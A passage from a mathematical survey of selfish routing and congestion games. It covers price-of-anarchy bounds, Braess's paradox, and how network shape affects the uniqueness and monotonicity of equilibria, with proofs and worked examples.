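The two limits can give noticeably different loads. Suppose one link has a constant cost of 100, the other has a cost equal to the square of its load, and demand is high enough that both are used. Under shrinking weights, the second link carries a load of 10. Under rare participation, its expected cost is $1 + 3x + x^2$, which reaches 100 at a mean load $x$ of about 8.6. Users avoid the second link a little more under rare participation because their own presence adds to its load and because busy moments raise a squared cost more than quiet moments lower it.

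The appropriate limit for real traffic depends on how much the loads fluctuate. Cominetti compares the limits with vehicle counts from a Dublin road in 2017 and 2018. On Thursdays between 7:00 and 7:10, the count ranged from roughly 90 to 165. The constant loads of the first limit cannot explain this spread, but a Poisson variable with a mean near the middle of the range would vary about as much. Weather and school holidays could also contribute to the variation, so the counts are consistent with the Poisson model but do not confirm it.

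## 1999 to 2009: how inefficient equilibrium can be, on any network

On the two links with costs 1 and $x$, equilibrium costs a third more than the best division of the traffic. This example does not show how large the waste can be on a city network with thousands of links. In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed comparing a game's worst equilibrium with the best outcome a planner could impose, and applied the idea to finitely many users who choose at random among parallel links. Papadimitriou later gave the name *price of anarchy* to the ratio of total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. With a continuum of users and separable, nondecreasing costs, all equilibria have the same link costs and therefore the same total cost, so every equilibrium gives the same ratio.

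Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, studied affine costs, $c_a(x_a) = q_a x_a + r_a$ with $q_a$ and $r_a$ nonnegative. They proved that the ratio of total cost at equilibrium to the minimum total cost is at most 4/3 on every network, with any number of origins and destinations. The two-link example attains this bound.

### A proof that takes one link at a time

The Beckmann potential gives a weaker bound almost for free. With affine costs, the area under a link's cost curve is at least half of load times cost, so $T \le 2\Phi$. The area is also never more than load times cost, so $\Phi \le T$. If $x$ is the equilibrium and $y$ is any other feasible division, then

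$$T(x) \le 2\Phi(x) \le 2\Phi(y) \le 2T(y).$$

Roughgarden and Tardos needed a longer argument to lower the bound from 2 to 4/3. They showed that halving the equilibrium loads gives the optimal loads for half the demand, then bounded the increase in total travel time from adding the other half of the demand.

Correa, Schulz and Stier Moses (2003), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, found a proof of a few lines. It starts from the variational inequality, by which no feasible division has a lower total bill at the equilibrium costs:

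$$T(x) = \sum_a c_a(x_a)\,x_a \;\le\; \sum_a c_a(x_a)\,y_a .$$

The right-hand side mixes the costs of one division with the loads of the other. On a single link,

$$c_a(x_a)\,y_a = c_a(y_a)\,y_a + q_a\,y_a(x_a - y_a).$$

The numbers $y_a$ and $x_a - y_a$ add up to $x_a$, so their product is at most $x_a^2/4$. The last term is therefore at most $q_a x_a^2/4$, which is no more than a quarter of $x_a c_a(x_a)$. Adding up over the links gives

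$$T(x) \le T(y) + \tfrac14\,T(x),$$

and so $T(x) \le \tfrac43\,T(y)$. Taking $y$ to be the optimum proves the theorem.

The proof uses the network only through the variational inequality, which holds on all networks. The remaining steps do not depend on which links form a route. Separability allows this because each term involves only two loads on the same link.

The theorem also limits Braess's paradox. The old loads remain feasible when a new link opens, so with affine costs the link can raise total cost by at most a third. Roughgarden and Tardos give a version of Braess's network that reaches this limit, with everyone's cost rising from 3/2 to 2. They apply the same bound to a weight hanging from strings and springs, where cutting a taut string can make the weight rise. However many strings and springs one cuts, the weight hangs at least three quarters as far below its support as before,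 provided it is still connected to the support.

### Steeper costs, and why two links are enough

For other cost functions, only the fraction 1/4 changes. Define

$$\beta = \sup\; \frac{y\,\big(c(v) - c(y)\big)}{v\,c(v)},$$

where $c$ ranges over the allowed cost functions, $v$ over positive loads with $c(v) > 0$, and $y$ over loads from 0 to $v$. The same steps give $T(x) \le T(y) + \beta\,T(x)$, so the price of anarchy is at most $1/(1-\beta)$.

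Two parallel links reach this bound. Suppose one link has the cost function $c$, the other has the constant cost $c(v)$, and the demand is $v$. At equilibrium everyone can take the first link, at a total cost of $v\,c(v)$. If a planner leaves only $y$ on the first link, the others still each have cost $c(v)$, and the total falls by $y(c(v) - c(y))$. With the best choice of $y$ and suitable $c$ and $v$, this reduction is as close as we like to a share $\beta$ of the equilibrium total.

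Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, had already proved by a different method that two parallel links suffice to produce the worst-case inefficiency, provided the class of cost functions includes the constants and $x\,c(x)$ is convex. If the class lacks constants, many identical parallel links can often approximate a constant-cost link, because each carries so little traffic that its cost stays close to its cost when empty.

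For polynomials of degree at most $n$ with nonnegative coefficients, reducing a load to a fraction $z$ reduces the cost to no less than a fraction $z^n$. So $\beta$ is the maximum of $z(1 - z^n)$, and the price of anarchy is

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{(n+1)^{1+1/n}}\right)^{-1}.$$

| Degree | Price of anarchy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 2.151 |
| 8 | 3.081 |

The formula grows without limit, roughly like $n/\ln n$. On two parallel links with costs 1 and $x^n$ and a demand of 1, the total cost at equilibrium is always 1, but for large $n$ a planner can bring it close to 0 by sending a small fraction of users to the first link.

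The Bureau of Public Roads formula has degree 4, so its worst case is 2.151, but reaching it requires extreme congestion because the constant part of the travel time adds nothing to the numerator of $\beta$. If no link exceeds its capacity at equilibrium, congestion accounts for at most 15/115 of any link's cost, and $\beta$ falls to at most that fraction of its worst-case value. The bound is then about 1.075, compared with about 1.61 for loads of up to twice the capacity.

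Queues are another case where the answer depends on how full the links are. If a link's cost is $1/(u - x)$, where $u$ is its capacity, Roughgarden's bound is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{u_{\min}}{u_{\min} - R}}\right),$$

where $u_{\min}$ is the smallest capacity and $R$ the most traffic allowed in the network. It is 1.5 when $R$ is three quarters of $u_{\min}$, and 5.5 when $R$ is 99 per cent of it.

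### Comparing with twice the demand

Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that the total cost at equilibrium is at most that of optimally routing twice the demand on the same network. This holds for any continuous, nondecreasing, separable cost functions, however steep.

This too has a short proof from the variational inequality. Let $y$ be feasible for twice the demand. Then $y/2$ is feasible for the original demand, so the total bill for $y$ at the equilibrium costs is at least $2T(x)$. On each link,

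$$c_a(x_a)\,y_a \le c_a(y_a)\,y_a + c_a(x_a)\,x_a .$$

If $y_a$ is at least $x_a$, the first term on the right is at least as large as the left side, because costs never decrease as flow increases. If $y_a$ is smaller, the second term is at least as large as the left side. Summing over $a$ gives $2T(x) \le T(y) + T(x)$, so $T(x) \le T(y)$.

When links behave like queues, doubling every capacity changes a link's cost from $1/(u-x)$ to $1/(2u-x)$. By a change of scale, the result then implies that selfish routing on the enlarged network costs no more than optimal routing on the original one, so an operator who can't control routes can do at least as well by doubling capacity.

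### Links with a hard limit

Some links cannot carry more than a certain load. Correa and colleagues call a division of traffic on such networks an equilibrium if no user has a faster route with room left on all its links. The total travel time can then differ between equilibria, and some equilibria are arbitrarily bad.

Their example is a Braess network with a demand of 1, in which the two links with cost $x$ can each carry only 1/2, plus a direct link with a large constant cost $M$. In one equilibrium, half the users take the route that includes both limited links, which fills them, so everyone else has to take the direct link and the total cost is $(M+1)/2$. In another, half the users take one limited link and half take the other, and the total cost is 3/2, whatever $M$ is.

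The bounds still hold for one kind of equilibrium, the one that minimises $\Phi$ subject to the capacities. It satisfies the variational inequality over all loads that meet them, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

### When links delay one another

If costs are not separable, the proof can no longer treat each link on its own, but it can sometimes treat them all at once. Write affine costs as $c(x) = Gx + r$, where $G$ is a matrix and $r$ lists the costs of the empty links. The step that used $y_a(x_a - y_a) \le x_a^2/4$ now needs

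$$y^{\mathsf T} G\,(x - y) \le \tfrac14\,x^{\mathsf T} G\,x .$$

If $G$ is symmetric and the costs are monotone, this follows from expanding $(y - x/2)^{\mathsf T} G\,(y - x/2) \ge 0$. So the bound of 4/3 still holds when any two links delay each other equally. Chau and Sim (2003) extended the theory to symmetric costs and to variable demand.

Asymmetric delays can do more damage. Suppose one unit of traffic must use a minor road that gives way to a main road. Another unit chooses between the main road and a bypass with a constant cost of 1. The costs are

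$$c_{\text{minor}} = x_{\text{minor}} + x_{\text{main}}, \qquad c_{\text{main}} = x_{\text{main}} .$$

At equilibrium the second group takes the main road at a cost of 1, while the first group's cost is 2, for a total of 3. If the second group took the bypass, its cost would still be 1 and the first group's would fall to 1, for a total of 2. The ratio is 3/2, even though the costs are affine and monotone. If each unit of main-road traffic delayed the minor road by $k \ge 1$ instead of 1, the ratio would be $1 + k/2$, which grows without limit as $k$ increases, though the costs stop being monotone once $k$ exceeds 2.

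Georgia Perakis's work on asymmetric costs, published in full in 2007, gives bounds that depend on how asymmetric the costs are. The argument of Correa and colleagues leads to a bound of this kind. Let $S$ be the symmetric part of $G$, that is $(G + G^{\mathsf T})/2$, for the links that congest, and suppose it is positive definite. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of

$$\frac{(Gx)^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} (Gx)}{x^{\mathsf T} S\,x}.$$

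The maximum of $y^{\mathsf T}G(x-y)$ over $y$ is then at most $\kappa/4$ times $x^{\mathsf T}Gx$, so the price of anarchy is at most $4/(4-\kappa)$ if $\kappa$ is below 4. For symmetric costs $\kappa = 1$, and the bound is again 4/3. For the minor and main roads $\kappa = 4/3$, and the bound is 3/2, which equals the ratio in the example.

An equilibrium can be efficient even when the game has no potential. The ring of three links with costs $2x_i + x_{i+1}$ has no potential, yet its only equilibrium, the even split, minimises total cost.

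### When large players split their traffic

Players who control a lot of traffic take into account some of the delay they cause. They therefore waste less when all the players are identical, as the formula of Altman and colleagues showed, but not always when the players differ.

In an example with three links, the cost of A equals its load, the cost of B is always 3/2, and the cost of C is always 2. One unit of small users can take A or B, and another unit can take A or C. At the Wardrop equilibrium, half of the first group and all of the second use A. Each user's cost is 3/2, and the total cost is 3.

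Suppose a single firm now controls the second group. To reduce its delay on A, the firm moves some of its traffic to C, but users from B take its place and the load on A stays at 3/2. The firm stops when half its traffic is on C, because its marginal cost on A has then fallen to $3/2 + 1/2 = 2$. Its cost has risen from 1.5 to 1.75, while the small users' cost is still 1.5, so the total is 3.25. The lowest possible total is 2.5, with the firm alone on A.

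The ratio here, 1.3, is still below 4/3, but the proof of 4/3 no longer applies. Adding up the players' own variational inequalities gives, for affine costs,

$$T(x) \le \sum_a c_a(x_a)\,y_a + \sum_a q_a \sum_i x_a^i\,(y_a^i - x_a^i).$$

The last sum is at most $\sum_a q_a y_a^2/4$, for the same reason as before. Since $x_a y_a + y_a^2/4$ is at most $y_a^2 + x_a^2/3$, we get $T(x) \le T(y) + T(x)/3$, which gives a bound of 3/2.

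The gap widens quickly for steeper costs. At degree 8, Roughgarden and Schoppmann's bound for splittable players is 512, compared with 3.08 for a continuum. If equal-sized players cannot split their traffic, the worst case is 5/2 even with affine costs. The comparison with twice the demand still holds for splittable players, but Roughgarden and Tardos show that it fails in general for unsplittable ones. Roughgarden notes that with players of noticeable size, parallel links no longer contain the worst cases, so the shape of the network matters again.

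### How the ratio changes with demand

A worst-case bound covers every demand, including the least fortunate. On the links with costs 1 and $x$, the ratio is 1 up to a demand of 1/2, climbs to 4/3 at a demand of 1, and is back to 8/7 at a demand of 2. Braess's original network has a similar rise and fall:

| Demand | Total cost at equilibrium | Lowest total cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
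| 2 | 104 | 103.4 | 1.006 |
| 3.64 | 314.0 | 252.5 | 1.244 |
| 4 | 348.9 | 287.4 | 1.214 |
| 6 | 552 | 498 | 1.108 |
| 20 | 3200 | 3200 | 1 |

Under general assumptions, the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, credit this result to Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues. In light traffic, users and the planner both prefer the routes that are quickest when empty. In heavy traffic, if the costs are polynomials of the same degree, the highest powers dominate. The costs then behave like multiples of the same power, for which the equilibrium is optimal.

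In between, the ratio has kinks where routes come into use or drop out. In Braess's network, the routes in use change at demands of about 3.64 and 8.89 in the equilibrium, and at exactly half those demands, about 1.82 and 4.44, in the optimum. The same halving occurs with all affine costs because the marginal cost at load $x_a$, which is $2q_a x_a + r_a$, equals the ordinary cost at load $2x_a$. The optimal flow at any demand is therefore half the equilibrium flow at twice that demand.

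Earlier work mostly varied one number, such as the total demand. Wang and colleagues let the demand of every origin–destination pair vary separately. They prove that, for smooth costs with $x\,c(x)$ convex, the demands at which the ratio has a kink take up no volume in the space of all demands. If every link's cost is either constant or has a positive slope, the kinks lie on a countable collection of smooth surfaces. With affine costs, there are finitely many surfaces, all flat, and they divide the space into regions. Within each region, the equilibrium uses the same routes. The highest ratio over a region occurs on its boundary, so one can find the worst demand without searching the interiors.

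One of their examples has links from A to B and from B to C, each with a cost equal to its load, and a direct link from A to C with cost $90 + x$. Suppose 30 users travel from A to B, 30 from B to C, and 15 from A to C. At equilibrium, the 15 all go through B. The two links through B then each have a load of 45, so the trip from A to C has a cost of 90, the same as the empty direct link, and the total cost is 4,050. If the 15 took the direct link instead, their cost would rise to 105 each, but the cost to each of the other 60 would fall from 45 to 30. The total would be 3,375, so the equilibrium total is 6/5 of what it could be. This demand is on a boundary, because one more user from A to C would bring the direct link into use.

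Wang and colleagues also computed the ratio for Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 76 links and 528 origin–destination pairs. With affine costs, they scaled all demands up together and found 247 points at which the routes used at the optimum changed, each matched by a change in the equilibrium routes at twice the demand. In one region they mapped in detail, the ratio never rose above 1.0031. Changing one pair's demand could also produce a kink by changing the routes another pair used. For instance, as more users travelled from node 10 to node 16, they kept to a single route, but users travelling from node 4 to node 16 stopped using one of theirs.

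### When users settle for nearly the best route

Drivers may not notice a small difference in travel time, or may accept a slightly slower route if a navigation app recommends it. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, every route in use takes at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as long as the fastest route. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) compares the total travel time in such an equilibrium with that in the exact equilibrium.

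If users accept routes slightly slower than the best, everyone's travel time can fall by a much larger percentage. Put ten copies of the pair of links with travel times 1 and $x$ end to end, with a demand of 1. At the exact equilibrium everyone takes the congestible link in every copy, for a total travel time of 10. Now let each user take the constant link in exactly one copy, with a tenth of the users doing so in each. The congestible links then carry 0.9, so each user's travel time is $9 \times 0.9 + 1 = 9.1$, while the fastest route takes 9. Each user's route is about 1 per cent slower than the best but takes 9 per cent less time than at the exact equilibrium. The user saves 0.1 in each of the nine copies where they take the congestible link, and still spends 1 in the other.

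The variational inequality explains the scale of the effect. Let $x$ be the exact equilibrium and $y$ an approximate one. The total bill for $y$ at its own costs is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the bill for $x$ at those costs. Combining this with the inequality for $x$ gives

$$\sum_a \big(c_a(y_a) - c_a(x_a)\big)(y_a - x_a) \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_a c_a(y_a)\,x_a .$$

For affine costs, the left-hand side is $\sum_a q_a (y_a - x_a)^2$. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ therefore limits the squared changes in load, so the changes themselves can be of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

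For polynomial costs of degree $d$, Cheng and Jiang prove that the largest relative decrease and increase in total cost are both about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is small, regardless of the number of links and origin–destination pairs. For affine costs, their exact bounds at a tolerance of 5 per cent are a 16 per cent decrease and a 28 per cent increase. An app that steers drivers well could use their tolerance to reduce total cost substantially, but without such guidance the same tolerance could make traffic considerably worse.

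Unlike the price of anarchy, these limits depend on the shape of the network. Suppose there is one origin and one destination, the network consists only of links joined end to end and side by side, and no route has more than $h$ links. Then the saving is at most about $h\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, and the increase is at most $\varepsilon$. Other networks can be more sensitive even when their routes are short. On a version of Braess's network whose routes have at most three links, Cheng and Jiang found changes of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in both directions.

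## 2005 to 2010: which network shapes keep the properties of parallel links

The worst-case price of anarchy does not depend on the shape of the network, but several convenient properties of parallel links do. Parallel links are free of Braess's paradox, and their loads never fall as demand rises. Equilibrium costs are unique even when users have different cost functions, and players who split their traffic have a unique Nash equilibrium. Each property extends to some larger class of networks, but the classes differ.

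The networks here have one origin and one destination unless stated otherwise. Traffic may use a link in either direction, and each direction has its own cost. A one-way street is a link whose cost in one direction is so high that no traffic goes that way.

### Series-parallel networks and Braess's paradox

A *series-parallel* network is one we can build from single links by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Equivalently, no two routes use the same link in opposite directions. Braess's network fails this condition if the new link between $b$ and $c$ is open both ways, because one route crosses it from $b$ to $c$ and another from $c$ to $b$. Electrical engineers call the shape of Braess's network the Wheatstone network.

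Milchtaich (2006), in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, proved that Braess's paradox never occurs on a series-parallel network if users are identical and costs are separable. On every other network, some cost functions produce it. The paradox here means any case in which raising link costs lowers the equilibrium cost, with closing a link as the extreme case. In one example, the cross road of a Wheatstone network deteriorates so much that drivers stop using it, and everyone's travel time falls from 21 minutes to 20.

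The proof that series-parallel networks are safe starts by comparing two divisions of traffic, $x$ and $y$, where $x$ serves at least as much demand as $y$. There is always a route on which every link has a positive load under $x$, and at least as large a load as under $y$. To find it, take the network apart:

- If it consists of two parts side by side, at least one part carries some traffic under $x$ and no less than under $y$. Look for the route there.
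- If it consists of two parts end to end, all the traffic passes through both. Find a suitable chain of links in each part and join them.

Repeating this reduces the problem to single links, where there is nothing left to prove.

Now let $x$ be the equilibrium at high costs $\hat c$, let $y$ be the equilibrium at lower costs $c$ with the same demand, and let $r$ be the route just found. Every link of $r$ carries traffic under $x$. On a series-parallel network, this makes $r$ one of the cheapest routes at $x$, even if nobody follows it from end to end. Writing $\hat L$ and $L$ for the two equilibrium costs, we get

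$$\hat L = \hat c_r(x) \;\ge\; \hat c_r(y) \;\ge\; c_r(y) \;\ge\; L .$$

The first inequality holds because every link of $r$ has at least as much load under $x$ as under $y$, and the second because $\hat c$ is the higher cost. The third holds because no route costs less than the equilibrium cost. So higher link costs cannot lower the equilibrium cost.

Braess's example has no such route, because opening the new link raises the loads on $ab$ and $cz$ from 3 to 4, and each of the three routes includes at least one of these links.

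For the other half of the theorem, suppose that a network is not series-parallel, so two routes pass through some pair of junctions in opposite orders. Following these routes outwards from the junctions leads to a copy of Braess's network, with chains of links in place of single links. We can choose link costs that produce the paradox in this copy and give every other route costs so high that no one uses it.

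This theorem covers only a single origin–destination pair. *Network Characterizations for Excluding Braess's Paradox* (Chen, Diao and Hu, 2016) extended the characterisation to several pairs, for networks with one-way links as well as two-way ones.

### When everyone could do better

On parallel links, no other division of the traffic is better for everyone than the equilibrium. Any other division puts more traffic on some link, and the travel time on that link is then at least the equilibrium travel time. On a series-parallel network, another division can be better for everyone.

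Milchtaich's example is a seaside town where visitors choose between two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday. When a share $x$ of the visitors goes to the North Beach, the cost to each of them is $2x$. The South Beach is farther away but longer, and the cost there is $2 + x$ when a share $x$ goes to it. At equilibrium everyone goes to the North Beach on both days, and each visitor's total cost is 4. If half the visitors went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each visitor's total cost would be $1 + 2.5 = 3.5$.

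The network consists of two pairs of parallel links joined end to end, so it is series-parallel. When fees count as part of the cost, the theorem implies that no entry fees for the separate beaches can lower everyone's cost. But a fee of 1.5 for visiting the North Beach on both days would lower it. Everyone would then take turns at the North Beach, so each person's cost would be 3.5 and nobody would pay the fee. The theorem does not apply to this fee because the cost of a weekend is no longer the sum of separate costs for Saturday and Sunday.

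We can get the same result with separable costs if they differ between users. If half the visitors face a high fee for the North Beach on Saturday and the other half face one on Sunday, each half avoids that beach on the day it would be charged, and everyone's cost falls from 4 to 3.5. Braess's paradox can therefore occur on a series-parallel network when users have different cost functions.

A network rules it out for users of all kinds only if every route has at least one link that no other route uses. Milchtaich calls such routes *linearly independent*. In these networks, any stretch of road that two routes share must start at the origin or end at the destination, so routes cannot merge in the middle and separate again, as the beach routes can.

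The argument for parallel links then carries over. Any change in the loads sends more users along some route on which no link has become less busy, and those users are no better off than at equilibrium. So no other division is better for everyone, even if every user has a different cost function. Milchtaich also proved the converse. If the routes are not linearly independent, then for some cost functions there is an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another division.

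### Users with different cost functions

Milchtaich had shown in 2000 that each user's equilibrium cost is unique on parallel links, even if users have different cost functions. The result requires every user's cost to increase strictly with load. If one group does not mind congestion, its members can choose any of the links that have the same cost for them, and their choices change everyone else's costs.

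In *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, Milchtaich (2005) identified all the other networks with this property. A *nearly parallel* network is either a single route or two separate routes from the origin to the destination, plus any number of extra links that all join the same two points on those routes. If the points are the origin and the destination, the network is parallel. If they are on the same route, the extra links are alternatives to one stretch of it. If they are on different routes, the result is Braess's network with one or more cross links.

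Each user's equilibrium cost is unique for all strictly increasing cost functions if and only if the network is nearly parallel or consists of nearly parallel networks joined end to end. In these networks, the link loads are also unique, and so is the mix of users on each link, apart from exceptional coincidences in the costs.

Equilibrium is therefore unique on Braess's network, as it is on parallel links, even though the network allows the paradox. To see why, let one road lead through $u$ and the other through $v$, with cross links between $u$ and $v$. Suppose there were two equilibria, and the second had more load on the link into $u$ but less on the link from $u$ to the destination. Then the second must also have more traffic crossing from $u$ to $v$, or less crossing back.

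But a user who crosses from $u$ to $v$ uses the link into $u$ and the link from $v$ to the destination. Both have become busier and their alternatives have become quieter, so nobody has a reason to start crossing. For the same reason, nobody who was crossing from $v$ to $u$ has a reason to stop. The two equilibria therefore cannot differ in this way. A longer argument rules out the case where both links of one road become busier.

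### A junction and a bypass

Uniqueness fails on a network only slightly larger than the beach example. Links A and B lead from the origin to a junction, links C and D lead from the junction to the destination, and a bypass goes directly from the origin to the destination. Milchtaich considers three groups of users, each with only one affordable route through the junction. With the sizes and costs multiplied by seven to avoid fractions, they are:

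| Group | Size | Route through the junction | Cost of that route | Cost of the bypass at load $x$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 3 | B, then C | $(6 + 3x_B) + 3x_C$ | $6x$ |
| II | 2 | B, then D | $8x_B + x_D$ | $6x$ |
| III | 2 | A, then C | $x_A + 8x_C$ | $6x$ |

In one equilibrium, group I takes the bypass at a cost of $6 \times 3 = 18$, and groups II and III go through the junction at a cost of $16 + 2 = 18$. Group I's cost at the junction would also be 18. In another equilibrium, group I goes through the junction at a cost of $15 + 9 = 24$, and groups II and III take the bypass at a cost of $6 \times 4 = 24$. Their cost at the junction would also be 24. Nobody can gain by switching alone in the second equilibrium, even though everyone's cost is a third higher than in the first.

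The loads on B, C and the bypass are 2, 2 and 3 in the first equilibrium, and 3, 3 and 4 in the second. All three loads can be higher in the second because a user from group I who goes through the junction loads both B and C, while a user from group II or III loads only one of them, plus a link that hardly congests. On parallel links each user loads exactly one link, so higher loads on some links always mean lower loads on others.

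If the constant 6 in group I's cost is slightly higher, only the lower-cost of the two equilibria remains. If it is slightly lower, any equilibrium must be near the higher-cost one, so a small improvement to link B for one group can raise everyone's cost from 18 to about 24. This is Braess's paradox on a series-parallel network, for users with different cost functions.

Uniqueness can fail even when travellers choose between links only once. Two links that merge into a shared last stretch, with one direct link alongside, form a nearly parallel network, but adding a second direct link can produce two equilibria. In Milchtaich's example, their average costs are 2.10 and 2.22. The routes are linearly independent, so neither equilibrium can be better for everyone, and one of the three groups does better in the equilibrium with the higher average cost.

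Equilibrium loads are unique on any network if users' cost functions for each link differ only by constants, as when some drivers dislike a tunnel or live nearer to a bridge. These constants cancel when we add the equilibrium conditions of two supposed equilibria, so the uniqueness argument of 1956 still applies. Several equilibria can exist only if users differ in how much congestion affects them.

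### Players who can divide their traffic

Orda and colleagues had shown that players who can split their traffic have a unique Nash equilibrium on parallel links, but not on every network. Richman and Shimkin proved that the networks that guarantee uniqueness are again exactly the nearly parallel networks and those made by joining nearly parallel networks end to end. Players may have different cost functions, as long as these meet essentially the same convexity conditions that Orda and colleagues used.

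When only parallel links join two junctions, the marginal cost of travelling from one to the other still summarizes each player's situation. Richman and Shimkin use this to extend the argument for parallel links to the cross links of Braess's network.

They also give a counterexample on the network with a junction and a bypass. One player has 6 units of traffic and two others have 4 each. In one equilibrium, the large player sends everything over the bypass and the smaller players avoid it. In the other, the smaller players send everything over the bypass and the large player avoids it. Both equilibria are strict, so neither depends on a tie between routes and both persist under small changes in the costs.

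In these examples, the same link delays different players by different amounts. With a continuum of users, several equilibria with different costs can occur only if users' costs differ in this way. It was an open question whether the same held for splittable players. Researchers had proved uniqueness when either all players control equal amounts of traffic or costs are polynomials of degree at most three. The Bureau of Public Roads formula has degree four, so the second result does not cover it.

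In 2009 Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues, in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*, gave the first examples of multiple equilibria when all players face the same delay on each link. With two players, the networks that guarantee a unique equilibrium are the generalised series-parallel networks, a wider class than the series-parallel networks. With many players of two types, the networks that guarantee it are exactly the series-parallel ones. The network with a junction and a bypass is series-parallel, so when all players face the same delays, it can have multiple equilibria only if there are at least three types of player.

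Later work replaced the condition on the network's shape with the condition that each player's options form a *matroid*. This means that, given any two options, a player can replace any link found only in the first with some link from the second and get another option. Parallel links satisfy this condition because each option is a single link. According to *Uniqueness of equilibria in atomic splittable polymatroid congestion games*, the equilibrium is unique for a large family of matroids. With at least three players whose options do not form matroids, there is always a game of the same structure with several equilibria. Uniqueness is still an open question for some matroids.

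### Merging users into larger players

Merging small users into large players can raise total cost, as in the three-link example with a firm. In that example, however, the firm and the small users had different links to choose from.

In *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (2010), Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang studied series-parallel networks where all players have the same origin and destination and face the same nondecreasing, convex link costs. They proved that however the users merge into splittable players, total cost at the Nash equilibrium is never higher than at the Wardrop equilibrium. Researchers already knew this for parallel links, for players of equal size, and for costs that are all multiples of the same power of the load.

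Bhaskar and colleagues begin the proof with affine costs and players of equal size. They then move traffic from the player meant to be smallest, spreading it evenly over the others, until that player has the intended size. They do the same for the next smallest, and so on, and show that total cost does not rise at any stage.

They can follow the loads through this process because series-parallel networks have a *nesting property*, meaning that a larger player has more traffic than a smaller one on every link that either of them uses. With affine costs, changing one player's demand therefore does not change the loads of any smaller player. Players who have already reached their intended sizes thus keep the same loads while the proof adjusts the others. The proof also shows that no convex costs can give a worse ratio than affine ones.

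On the two links with costs 1 and $x$, two equal players with a total demand of 1 have a total cost of 0.778. If one player instead has 0.8 of the traffic and the other 0.2, the small player sends everything over the second link. The large player sends 0.4 over it, because its marginal cost there is then $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, the same as on the first link. Total cost falls to $0.4 + 0.6^2 = 0.76$, compared with 1 at the Wardrop equilibrium and 0.75 at the optimum.

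The theorem also implies that, on series-parallel networks, any bound on the price of anarchy for a continuum of users applies to splittable players. For polynomials of degree 8, for example, this lowers the bound from 512 to 3.08. Bhaskar and colleagues also show that with $n$ players, total cost at equilibrium is at most $n$ times the minimum, whatever the degree.

### Loads that never fall as demand rises

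If loads never fall as demand rises, a link that comes into use stays in use. The set of links in use can then change at most once per link, which rules out the exponential number of breakpoints that Klimm and Warode found on general networks.

Parallel links keep this property even when different groups of users may use different links. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2023), in *Monotonicity of Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that the equilibrium loads do not fall when any group's demand rises. (If the costs are not strictly increasing there may be several equilibria, and one has to choose suitable loads from among them.)

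Suppose three links have costs $1 + x$, $x$ and $2 + x$ at load $x$. One group can use the first two links, another can use the last two, and each has a demand of 2. At equilibrium the cost is 7/3 for everyone, and the loads are 4/3, 7/3 and 1/3. If the first group's demand rises to 3, the cost rises to 8/3 and each load rises by 1/3. The third link gets busier even though the first group cannot use it, because that group displaces some of the other group's traffic from the second link.

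In the proof, one group's demand rises slightly, which can affect only links whose cost equalled that group's cost before the rise. If the load on one of these links fell, some users must have moved from links whose load did not rise to links whose load did. But all these links had the same cost before, so the links with more load now cost more, and nobody would have moved to them.

With a single origin and destination, the property extends to all series-parallel networks. It goes no further, because every other network contains a copy of Braess's network, on which we can choose costs that make a load fall. For example, let the links from the origin to $u$ and from $v$ to the destination have a cost equal to their load, let the links from the origin to $v$ and from $u$ to the destination cost 1, and let a free link lead from $u$ to $v$. As demand $d$ grows, the equilibrium changes as follows:

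| Demand $d$ | Load on the free link | Cost per user | Cost per user without the free link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | $d$ | $2d$ | $1 + d/2$ |
| 1 to 2 | $2 - d$ | $2$ | $1 + d/2$ |
| Above 2 | 0 | $1 + d/2$ | $1 + d/2$ |

The pattern is the same as in Braess's own example, with the harmful range now between demands of 2/3 and 2.

Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, proved that part of this pattern holds generally when costs are affine. Any set of routes that causes the paradox at one demand must lower the equilibrium cost at some smaller demand. A road that is harmful at rush hour may therefore be useful at night, so a planner considering closing it needs to look at the whole range of demand.

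They also found a sign of the paradox that can be checked without closing any roads. In the example, the cost per user rises with demand at a rate of 2, then 0, then 1/2. If this rate increases, as it does here at a demand of 2, Braess's paradox occurs in the network at some demand. On parallel links with affine costs, the rate can only fall, since each link that comes into use takes a share of any further traffic. For the three links with costs $2x$, $1+x$ and $4+x$ from the 1956 theory, the rate falls from 2 to 2/3 to 2/5.

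Such shortcuts are valuable because detecting the paradox is NP-hard in general, even with affine costs, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all networks. An increasing rate is enough to show that the paradox occurs, but Verbree and Cherukuri's complete test needs too many comparisons to be practical on large networks. They also cite a proof that, as random networks grow, the chance that some set of links causes the paradox at some demand approaches one.

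With several origins and destinations, a simple network shape is no longer enough to keep the properties of parallel links. Cominetti and colleagues retell an example that Fisk published in 1979. It uses the same three links as Wang and colleagues' example. The cost of the links from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$ equals their load, and the direct link from $a$ to $c$ costs $90 + x$, where $x$ is its load. The demands are 1 from $a$ to $b$, 100 from $b$ to $c$ and 20 from $a$ to $c$, and the trip from $b$ to $c$ costs 103. If the demand from $a$ to $b$ rises to 4, some of the traffic from $a$ to $c$ moves to the direct link, and the cost of the trip from $b$ to $c$ falls to 102.

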